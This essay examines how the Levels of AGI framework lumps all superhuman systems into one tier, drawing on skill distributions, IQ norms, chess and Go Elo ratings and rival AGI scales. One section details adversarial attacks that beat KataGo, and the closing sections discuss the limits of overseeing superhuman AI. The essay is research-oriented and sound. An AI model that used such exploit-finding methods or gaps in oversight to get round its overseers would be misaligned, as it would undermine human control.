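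| Share of people above this point | Bell curve (standard deviations above average) | Heavy tail (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (median) | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10 (90th percentile) | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100 (99th percentile) | 2.33 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 32 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 6.33 | 89,000 |

In the heavy-tailed skill, a person at the 99th percentile scores seven times as much as the median person, and the one-in-a-million person scores 100 times as much as the person at the 99th percentile. The Virtuoso level would therefore cover people whose scores differ by a factor of 100. A system that scores 100,000 and one that scores 100 million would both outscore everyone in the world, so both would be at 100 percent.

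The standard deviation doesn't work as a unit here because it is infinite for this distribution. An evaluator could still calculate one from a sample, but it would tend to grow with the sample size.

The shape of a skill's distribution also depends on what the evaluator measures. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and each extra standard deviation of ability doubles a person's output. A person at the 99th percentile then produces five times as much as the median person, and the one-in-a-million person produces 27 times as much. Output therefore has a long tail, although each person's percentile is the same for output as for ability.

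### What shape do real skills have?

Researchers who study job performance long assumed that it follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested this on 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In one sample of 25,006 researchers who had published in the top five agriculture journals over nine and a half years, 460 had ten or more papers. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation predicts about 35. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with a predicted five. O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that individual performance follows a power law, a type of heavy-tailed curve that includes the Pareto distribution.

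Some of these tests used data that were unlikely to fit a bell curve. The agriculture authors averaged 1.9 papers with a standard deviation of 2.5, so a bell curve would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of papers. The sample also left out everyone who had published nothing in those journals. Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the extreme results may have come from the performance measures. Their seven criteria for a suitable measure include that it should reflect people's behaviour and combine several kinds of behaviour. A count of award nominations seems to meet these criteria poorly, since it also depends on the judges.

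Aguinis later helped revise the power-law claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven possible distribution shapes on 229 samples of individual output. A pure power law best described only 2 percent of the samples, and a bell curve best described 5 percent. Curves with an exponential tail, which is heavier than a bell curve's but much lighter than a power law's, best described 75 percent. In the simplest such curve, the one-in-a-million person scores three times as much as a person at the 99th percentile, compared with 100 times in the Pareto example.

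Fit alone did not always determine the choice of curve. The agriculture sample, for example, was assigned an exponential tail because a tie-breaking rule favours curves with fewer possible shapes.

Programming offers a cleaner comparison because researchers can give many people the same task. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen analysed 21 tasks, each completed by 15 to 494 developers, and defined productivity as one divided by the time taken. On every task, the distribution of productivity had a longer tail at the high end than at the low end. The tails were heavier than a bell curve's, but a pure power law fitted best on only one task, which 15 developers had completed acceptably. On average, the top fifth of developers were 2.8 times as productive as the rest. Some of this difference was luck or a good day. In the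 two data sets where Jørgensen could check, over a third of the variation came from the same developers doing better on some tasks than on others.

So the evidence mostly favours something between the table's two columns, at least for output. That evidence is much weaker for the most extreme performers, because a sample of 494 developers, or even 25,006 researchers, contains few or no one-in-a-million people.

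### The best person depends on the size of the group

Comparing extremes can be misleading. In 1967, Grant and Sackman reported a now-famous ratio of 28 to 1 between the slowest and fastest programmers. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) calls the number incorrect as well as misleading. According to Jørgensen, a reanalysis of Sackman's data gives an average ratio of about 4 to 1 in groups of four or five developers doing the same task in the same environment. Jørgensen adds that researchers can easily get a very high ratio by testing many developers, since a larger group is likely to include both a faster and a slower person.

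The threshold for "100 percent of humans" has the same weakness because it depends entirely on the best person in the group. When a group grows from a thousand people to a million, the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles stay roughly where they were, but the best score rises from around 3.1 standard deviations to around 4.75 in a bell-curve skill, and from around 32 to around 1,000 in the heavy-tailed skill. A system at 5 standard deviations has about a 75 percent chance of beating everyone in a group of a million, but in a group of eight billion, about 2,300 people would beat it.

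Since the framework compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, a system needs a smaller lead over the average to be Superhuman at a rare skill than at a common one. If only 100 people have a skill, the best of them is likely to be around 2.33 standard deviations above their average. A system slightly above that point could be Superhuman at the rare skill, while the same lead would only just make it a Virtuoso at a skill that a million people have.

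The best human score also depends on chance, especially when the skill has a heavy tail. If many groups of a million people learned the bell-curve skill, the best score would fall between 4.7 and 5.0 standard deviations in half of the groups. For the heavy-tailed skill, it would fall between about 850 and 1,860 in half of them. The standard for Level 5 could therefore double just because one exceptionally talented person took up the skill.

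### The same problem in IQ tests

IQ tests also rank a person against a norm group. Test designers give the questions to a sample of people, rank the results within each age group and convert the ranks to scores on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, on most modern tests, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means a person did better than about 98 percent of people their age, but it does not show how much more they can do than those people.

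High scores are difficult to support because so few people in the norm group have them. The norms for the WISC-V, an intelligence test for children, are based on 2,200 children, only 16 of whom scored 150 or more on any composite. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) note in *Extended Norms* that the bell curve predicts an overall IQ of 180 or higher for only one child in 20 million. The standard scales of two other major tests, the WAIS-5 and the Stanford-Binet 5, end at 160, according to *What does an IQ of 165 mean*, a guide from the test company Riot IQ.

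Raiford and colleagues extended the WISC-V scale for highly gifted children. On each subtest, the ordinary norms converted a range of results to the same top score of 19, so children who performed differently could receive the same score. The new norms raised that maximum to 28, and about 43 percent of a group of 108 highly gifted children then received a higher overall IQ.

The extended composite scores go up to 210, although the highest overall IQ in the gifted group was 162. On a bell curve, an IQ of 210 corresponds to about one person in nine trillion, more than a thousand times the world's population. A score that high cannot be a rank among real people, so it depends on the assumption that the bell curve continues.

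The Mega Test, which *Omni* magazine published in 1985, was meant to measure intelligence up to the one-in-a-million level. It had 48 questions and no time limit, and people took it at home with reference books. Redvaldsen (2020), in *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?*, recalculated the norms from about 3,250 readers' results by assuming a bell curve and using IQ scores that readers had reported from earlier tests. The best reader answered 45 questions correctly, which Redvaldsen converted to an IQ of 170. No one scored higher, so the new norms list 46, 47 and 48 correct answers all as "170+".

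That entry is much like the Superhuman tier, except that IQ testers can look for more gifted people, while nobody can recruit people better than the best human. Harder questions wouldn't help either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI benchmarks, where the spread between leading models' scores shrinks as they approach full marks, until the benchmark can no longer separate them. A harder benchmark can spread those scores out again. It could also show that one superhuman system solves twice as many problems as another, but both would still outperform 100 percent of humans.

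The framework has a single tier above human ability because it measures performance by rank among humans. That tier doesn't show how much superhuman systems differ or whether their abilities have a limit. A system at 100 percent may be slightly better than the best person and have almost no room to improve, or it may be far ahead and still improving quickly. Telling these cases apart requires a measure that can keep rising after a system beats everyone, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

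## What do chess and Go show about differences among superhuman systems?

A chess or Go program that has beaten every human can still play other programs, and the results show how far apart the programs are. These results are the clearest evidence that the framework's top tier contains large differences. Games also show that a program can be far better than the best human on average and still have a weakness that an ordinary player could learn to exploit.

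### How Elo ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. After a game, each player's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) multiplies that difference by 10 for top players, so a grandmaster who draws with someone rated 200 points lower loses 2.6 points.

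The formula also works in reverse. A player who scores a share *s* of the available points is 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rating points ahead. At 100 percent this is infinite, so a match that one side wins completely doesn't show how far ahead the winner is, just as a percentile of 100 doesn't. Opponents of intermediate strength solve this problem. If A scores 90 percent against B, and B scores 90 percent against C, then A is about 760 rating points ahead of C, even if C has never beaten A.

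### Four versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go programs improved so quickly that they made most of their progress above human level. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives ratings for four versions, based mainly on games played at five seconds per move.

| Version | Results against people | Rating | Lead over previous version | Expected score against previous version |
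|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion Fan Hui (2015) | 3,144 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 (2016) | 3,739 | 595 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online (2017) | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | none reported | 5,185 | 327 | 87% |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating is 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's, so AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 4,100 under the standard Elo formula, which uses base 10. Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give AlphaGo Lee one win in 38 games. But they also write that a 200-point gap means a 75 percent chance of winning, which fits only the standard formula.

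The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 was an earlier one than the program rated 5,185, with a smaller network and three days of training instead of 40. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The score alone shows only that its rating lead was probably more than about 600 points, because a program 600 points ahead would have roughly a one in 20 chance of winning all 100 games. The 40-day version's match against AlphaGo Master is a better test of the ratings. The rating formula predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

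The gap between these programs and the best human players is less certain. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which would place those players slightly below AlphaGo Lee. But the link between the programs' ratings and human ratings is weak. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would have been unrealistically high. Both matches were short, and neither involved the two strongest versions.

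These ratings make AlphaGo's placement in the AGI levels table look odd. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo at Level 4 (Virtuoso) and AlphaZero at Level 5 (Superhuman). For AlphaGo, they cite both the 2016 paper on AlphaGo Fan and the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, so the entry covers programs rated more than 2,000 points apart. Lee Sedol's one win is a reason to keep AlphaGo Lee out of the top tier, but AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero surely belong there. Morris and colleagues probably treated AlphaGo as a single program and were thinking of the match against Lee Sedol.

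AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), describes the best existing chess programs as superhuman. AlphaZero played 100 games against one of them, Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. This score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, but the framework places both programs at the same level.

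### The best chess program and the best human

Magnus Carlsen led FIDE's list of 1 March 2026 with a rating of 2840, according to Chess.com's *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Stockfish 17.1 led the May 2026 blitz list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, with a rating of 3792. The gap of 952 points would mean Carlsen could expect about one draw in every 120 games against Stockfish.

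The subtraction is not really valid, because the ratings come from separate pools of players. FIDE rates games between people, while the 2,782 programs on CCRL's blitz list play one another. Two pools share a scale only if members of one play members of the other. Elo's formula predicts results only from the differences between ratings, so CCRL could add 500 points to every program without changing a single prediction.

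The playing conditions differ too. Carlsen's rating comes from games that last for hours, while programs on the blitz list get two minutes plus one second per move. Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that the testers adjust these times to the speed of a specific Intel processor from 2013. The same program would be stronger on a faster computer.

The same program can have very different ratings on different lists. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 4081 in Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. That is 289 points above the program's later blitz rating. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) gives Stockfish 18, the successor to 17.1, a Chess960 rating of 4103. The two versions' ratings can be meaningfully compared because both are from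 the Chess960 list, but the 22-point gap is about as large as the margins of error.

The strongest chess programs are close in strength. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, lost six consecutive finals of a major computer championship, but it scored between 41.5 and 48 percent in them, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). Those scores correspond to deficits of 14 to 60 Elo points. The gap between programs and people is much larger, and it is harder to measure with ordinary games because people hardly ever win or draw.

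### Starting without a piece

In a handicap match, the stronger player gives up material until the contest is roughly even. The size of the handicap then measures the gap between the players without the need for hundreds of one-sided games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs several versions of Leela that start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. A master with an extra rook would normally beat another master easily.

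| Handicap | Leela's opponents | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly blitz | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | players with an average rating of 2166 | slow | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | blitz | 14–20 |

Nakamura was second to Carlsen on the March 2026 list. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also drew a match in which Leela started without its queen. That match was at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

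Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the most careful test, held in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games it started without one of its rooks, it won 18, drew eight and lost five. That score of 71 percent corresponds to a lead of 155 rating points, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess. A few years earlier, the same organiser had held a similar event in which another program, Komodo, gave up only a knight.

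Leela's advantage depends very much on how much time its human opponents have. Playing blitz without a rook against top-50 grandmasters, it had a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook, and with one rated about 2600 if it gave up a knight. If so, Carlsen should score about 80 percent against it in slow games with an extra knight. So Leela may be more than a rook better than top grandmasters at blitz but less than a knight better than Carlsen in slow games.

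Leela loses its advantage at blitz when the handicap is large enough. In a 2026 challenge, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high blitz rating who outscored Leela after it exchanged its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20–14. No other player scored more than half the points, and most weren't close.

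These results depend on specialised play. Kaufman's versions mostly use networks trained for handicap games, and keep positions complicated so that people make mistakes. A program that chose its moves assuming perfect replies might do much worse. But a program that could only just beat the best human on equal terms could hardly give top grandmasters a rook, and the framework would put it at Level 5 alongside Kaufman's versions.

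### How weak players beat a superhuman program

Ratings and handicaps both measure strength as a single quantity, so a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat a weak one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an exception. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary by having it play fixed copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When planning ahead, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it could not see the network's weights. It started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

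The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against that version.

They repeated the training against this version and got a more serious attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer,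 the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. No set of Elo ratings can fit both those losses and its 97.3 percent score against KataGo. That score would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above the best professionals, who are far above the amateurs. But the amateurs would have to be rated above the adversary because they beat it.

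People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

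KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **More training on attack positions.** A new adversary won 56 percent of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move. Another found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91 percent against a version from December 2023 that used less search.
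- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The defended program beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power, won 81 percent of games when that program examined 512 positions per move.
- **A different type of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that works differently from KataGo's. Ring attacks beat it too.

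The defences made attacks harder, and the attacks often required more resources, so a much larger defensive effort might still succeed. But all three defences failed, even though the game has fixed rules and people can easily learn to avoid the attack.

The 2022 version of KataGo easily outperforms every human on average, but it does not beat every person head to head, since Pelrine won most games against it. If the top tier requires beating each person, KataGo stopped qualifying when people learned the trick, although the program had not changed. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

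More levels based on average strength would not solve this. KataGo becomes much stronger when it examines more positions, but the attack still worked at the highest setting Wang and colleagues tried. A high rating therefore does not guarantee that a system has no simple weakness, and an evaluator who cares about reliability would have to search for such weaknesses separately.

### The limits of games as evidence

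Some games leave little or no room to improve on the best players. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program can't lose to any future program, however intelligent. A better program could improve on it only by winning more often against weaker opponents, for example by setting traps. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so no system could reach Level 5 at it.

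Nobody has solved chess, but draws already limit how much its best programs can gain. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, which puts it 100 rating points ahead of its opponents on average. If a successor turned every loss into a win but drew the same games, it would gain only about 40 points. To gain more, it would have to win some of the drawn games, and even perfect play can't force a win unless the opponent makes a losing mistake. Go has more room for large gaps, partly because its usual scoring rules include a half-point that prevents draws.

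A bigger limitation is that most real tasks have no opponent and no clear result. Evaluators can create a contest by showing judges two answers to the same question and calculating Elo ratings from their votes, as some chatbot leaderboards do, but the judges have to be able to tell which answer is better. A person who can't follow either of two superhuman legal arguments may choose the more persuasive one. In chess and Go, the rules determine the winner even if spectators don't understand the moves. Proof checkers such as Lean do something similar for mathematics, but they can only confirm that two proofs are correct, not determine which took more ability to find.

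## Do other AGI scales rise above human level, and do they need to?

Researchers proposed at least five other ways of grading general AI in 2025 and 2026. All of them either stop at human level or put everything above it in a single level, as the 2023 framework does. That is reasonable for tracking progress towards AGI, but it works less well for safety, because the difficulty of overseeing a system depends on how far its abilities exceed those of its overseer.

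### Scales that stop at human level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and narrower ones within them, such as remembering a short list of digits.

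Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and described tasks for each, many adapted from tests for people. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system that can do all the tasks scores 100 percent, which counts as AGI. They specified types of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. They graded two OpenAI models themselves.

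| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

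Both models are now old, so their totals are mainly of historical interest, but the mathematics scores still show the scale's ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025 because the tasks go no further than calculus. A model that could also prove important new theorems would not score any higher. Each ability has its own ceiling, so a system can be far above human level at several abilities while its total is well below 100.

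Hendrycks and colleagues capped the scale deliberately. They wanted to measure how much of an educated person's ability a system has, and the cap prevents exceptional mathematical ability from making up for a lack of memory. They warn that a system that scored 90 percent overall would still have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero for storing long-term memories. A score of 100 percent is still a high bar for a person because it requires mastery of all ten abilities, not just a college degree.

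A scale of breadth also has a natural end at human level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited supervision, on four dimensions, one of which is generality. Its five levels, above a zero for systems that can do nothing useful, are

1. one task;
2. a group of closely related tasks, such as board games;
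3. several different kinds of task;
4. most kinds of human cognitive task;
5. all human cognitive tasks.

They put AlphaGo at level 1, a Waymo self-driving car at level 2 and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3. Level 5 would include both a system that did every human task about as well as people do and one that did every task far better than anyone.

The other three dimensions are autonomy, the complexity of an agent's goals, and efficacy, which is how much the agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. None of them uses human skill as its upper limit. AlphaGo scores only 1 out of 5 for efficacy because it can affect only a game of Go, while a Waymo car scores 4 because its actions on the road can have irreversible effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want stricter safety rules for agents with greater efficacy. Two equally superhuman systems could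 therefore need very different rules, and a scale of ability would not show this difference, however many levels it had.

Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework gives a system ten scores, each the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms, so no score can exceed 100. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles: a system below the human median on at least one faculty, one above the median on all ten, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. The caption to their chart of the last profile sets a stricter standard, that the system beats the highest human score on every faculty. At the 99th percentile, about ten people in a sample of 1,000 could still outscore the system on any given faculty, whereas none could under the caption's standard.

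The framework can still distinguish superhuman systems by speed. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure response speed separately, because a system that fixes a programming error in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Two systems that are both more accurate than everyone in the sample could still differ greatly in speed. The researchers also suggest calculating scores with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. With hard enough questions, these estimates could keep rising after a system passed the best person, but converting them to percentages of people would again hide differences between systems above that level.

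### Scales with a level for superintelligence

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2023 framework, described a shorter sequence in a Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). It runs from minimal AGI to full AGI and then ASI. A minimal AGI can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. A full AGI can do everything human minds have shown to be possible, including exceptional work such as inventing a theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Legg separates the two because building a system with typical human abilities wouldn't prove that its builders know how to make one with extraordinary abilities.

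Legg would test for minimal AGI in two steps. The system would first take a large set of tests for which typical human performance is known, and failing any of them would rule it out. A team of people with full access to the system's inner workings would then spend a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they found nothing, Legg would accept the system as AGI for most practical purposes. This search becomes uninformative above human level for the same reason a percentile does. Once a system has no weaknesses relative to people, the team finds nothing, whether the system is slightly or vastly better than people.

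According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He is much vaguer about ASI, which he describes as an AGI that is somehow far beyond what humans can reach. He has tried several times to define it properly and says every definition had "some sort of significant problems". By contrast, a system could meet the 2023 definition by being only slightly better than the best person at every task. Legg's newer sequence has no name for such a system, which would be past full AGI but not far enough ahead to count clearly as ASI.

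Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, tries to replace such descriptions with numerical thresholds. An evaluator groups tests into families, such as reasoning, planning and tool use, and takes the system's worst result in each family. To reach a level, the system must pass that level's threshold in every family and still pass after small changes to the tests. The levels run from 0 to 4, and the top level, labelled "AGI", requires sustained self-improvement without human help, which Chojecki calls a behavioural analogue of "superintelligent" performance. The paper contains no measurements of real systems.

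Chojecki measures self-improvement by a coefficient, κ, the rate at which a system's score changes over time. A positive κ means the system is getting better, but it doesn't show how good the system is. A weak chess program that is still learning has a positive κ, while a checkers program that already plays perfectly has a κ of zero because it has nothing left to improve. Self-improvement may be an important warning sign, since a system that improves itself could soon be much more capable, but measuring it is a poor substitute for measuring ability.

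Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), from the previous month, adds a fifth level for superintelligence. A system at this level must outperform teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, in every family of tests. It must also keep improving without slowing down much, work cheaply, and regularly add useful new tools to itself.

The size of its lead over the experts seems at first to matter. Let *d* be the system's average lead in one family of tests, *s* the standard deviation of that lead from task to task, and *n* the number of tasks. Chojecki defines the margin as

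*d* / (*s*/√*n*)

and suggests requiring a margin of at least 2. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that *s* is 0.1.

| Average lead (*d*) | Number of tasks (*n*) | Margin | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 1 | no |
| 0.02 | 400 | 4 | yes |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 10 | yes |
| 0.10 | 25 | 5 | yes |

A system with the same small lead over the experts fails a short test and passes a long one. Its margin on 2,500 tasks is twice that of a system with five times the lead that took only 25 tasks. This is because the formula measures how confident an evaluator can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Dividing *d* by *s* alone would measure the distance, which is 0.2 for the first three rows and 1 for the last, regardless of test length.

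Another of Chojecki's conditions does require a distance, because the system's overall score must be at least two steps above the score at which it qualified as an AGI. In one version, each step divides the shortfall from full marks by a fixed number. If that number is about 2.7, as in Chojecki's illustration, a system that qualified with 0.90 would need to reach about 0.986. But the evaluator decides what earns full marks, and may choose the performance of an expert team. The score then stops rising when the system matches the team, so the condition can't measure how far the system exceeds the team.

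Chojecki also proves that, under certain assumptions, a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 in finite time. One assumption is that its margin over the experts grows at a fixed rate or faster until it passes the threshold. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the theorem is weak evidence that real systems will behave this way.

| Scale | What it grades | Highest level | Levels above the best human |
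|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (2023) | skill and breadth | outperforms all humans | one |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, generality (2025) | breadth | all human cognitive tasks | none |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | ten mental abilities | a highly proficient, well-educated adult | none |
| Chojecki, longer version (2025) | test scores and self-improvement | superintelligence | one, with a test of significance |
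| Legg's sequence (2025) | general ability | ASI | one, with no agreed threshold |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | percentile on ten faculties | outperforms the whole human sample | none |

### The case for a single tier

A scale needs detail only where its users have something to compare. Morris and colleagues wanted to grade progress toward AGI, and Burnell and colleagues still describe the levels as stages on the path toward general intelligence. In 2023 the best general systems were at Level 1, four levels below Superhuman. Dividing the top tier would have created several levels that no general system had reached and no existing test could tell apart. In 2026 there is still no general system at Level 5, although several very different narrow systems were already there when the framework appeared.

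*From AGI to ASI* offers a more theoretical reason. Genewein and colleagues base their view of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Intelligence is a continuum on this measure, so they see no need for precise thresholds as long as AGI and ASI are clearly far apart. They note that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI. They don't give it a level because they need only two widely separated points to discuss how AI might get from AGI to ASI, for example through more computing power or through AI systems that improve AI.

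The continuum is not a reason to have fewer lines, though it is a good reason not to argue about their exact positions. Human skill is also a continuum, and Morris and colleagues still drew lines at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. Doctors divide blood pressure into ranges because they treat people differently as it rises. Dividing the range above human ability would also be useful if people needed to treat AI systems differently as they moved further into it.

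Legg's failed attempts to define the start of superintelligence are a more practical argument for restraint. He has worked on measuring machine intelligence for about two decades, and he and Marcus Hutter devised the score that Genewein and colleagues use. If he can't define that threshold to his own satisfaction, dividing superintelligence into three or four levels might not make it any clearer.

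Many of the most urgent decisions may not depend on a general level of ability. Shah and colleagues write that different capabilities make different severe harms possible, so no single level of general ability marks where the danger begins. Google DeepMind therefore looks for specific dangerous capabilities. Its researchers work out how someone could cause severe harm with an AI system, choose tasks that represent the necessary abilities, and decide what score would be worrying. They try to have security measures and access restrictions ready before a model reaches that score.

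Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish AGI and superintelligence from several other kinds of AI that matter for strategy, some of which they say could arrive before AGI. These include "pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce dangerous new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Software security already shows that a single ability can develop well ahead of the others. Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 an AI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand Linux kernel flaws that could give users extra privileges, and drafted patches for them. A developer deciding who should have access to such a system would learn much more from a test of its hacking skills than from its general level.

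Shah and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds of this kind work only if researchers identify a risk before it causes severe harm. That becomes harder when a system can do things that no person can, because people may not think of them. The thresholds also don't measure what matters for oversight. A test can show that a model is able to attack a power grid without showing whether its overseers would notice if it tried.

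### What Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves unmeasured

The best argument for dividing the top tier comes from the same safety plan. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level, and they treat more powerful systems as a serious possibility to prepare for. They add that even AI with ordinary human abilities could achieve things far beyond people if it ran much faster and at much greater scale. They expect that supervising a system more capable than its overseer will be difficult and get harder as the gap widens. If so, how far a system exceeds human ability matters for safety.

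Their main response to this difficulty is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. It aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an answer and could think about them without limit. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides between them. The judge might recognise a subtle error once one copy has explained it, even if they couldn't have spotted it alone.

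The plan covers moderately stronger systems but not superintelligence, so its scope ends somewhere above human level. Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence to future research partly because nobody knows what abilities it would have. A regulator who knew only that a system was at Level 5 couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind claimed to be able to oversee it.

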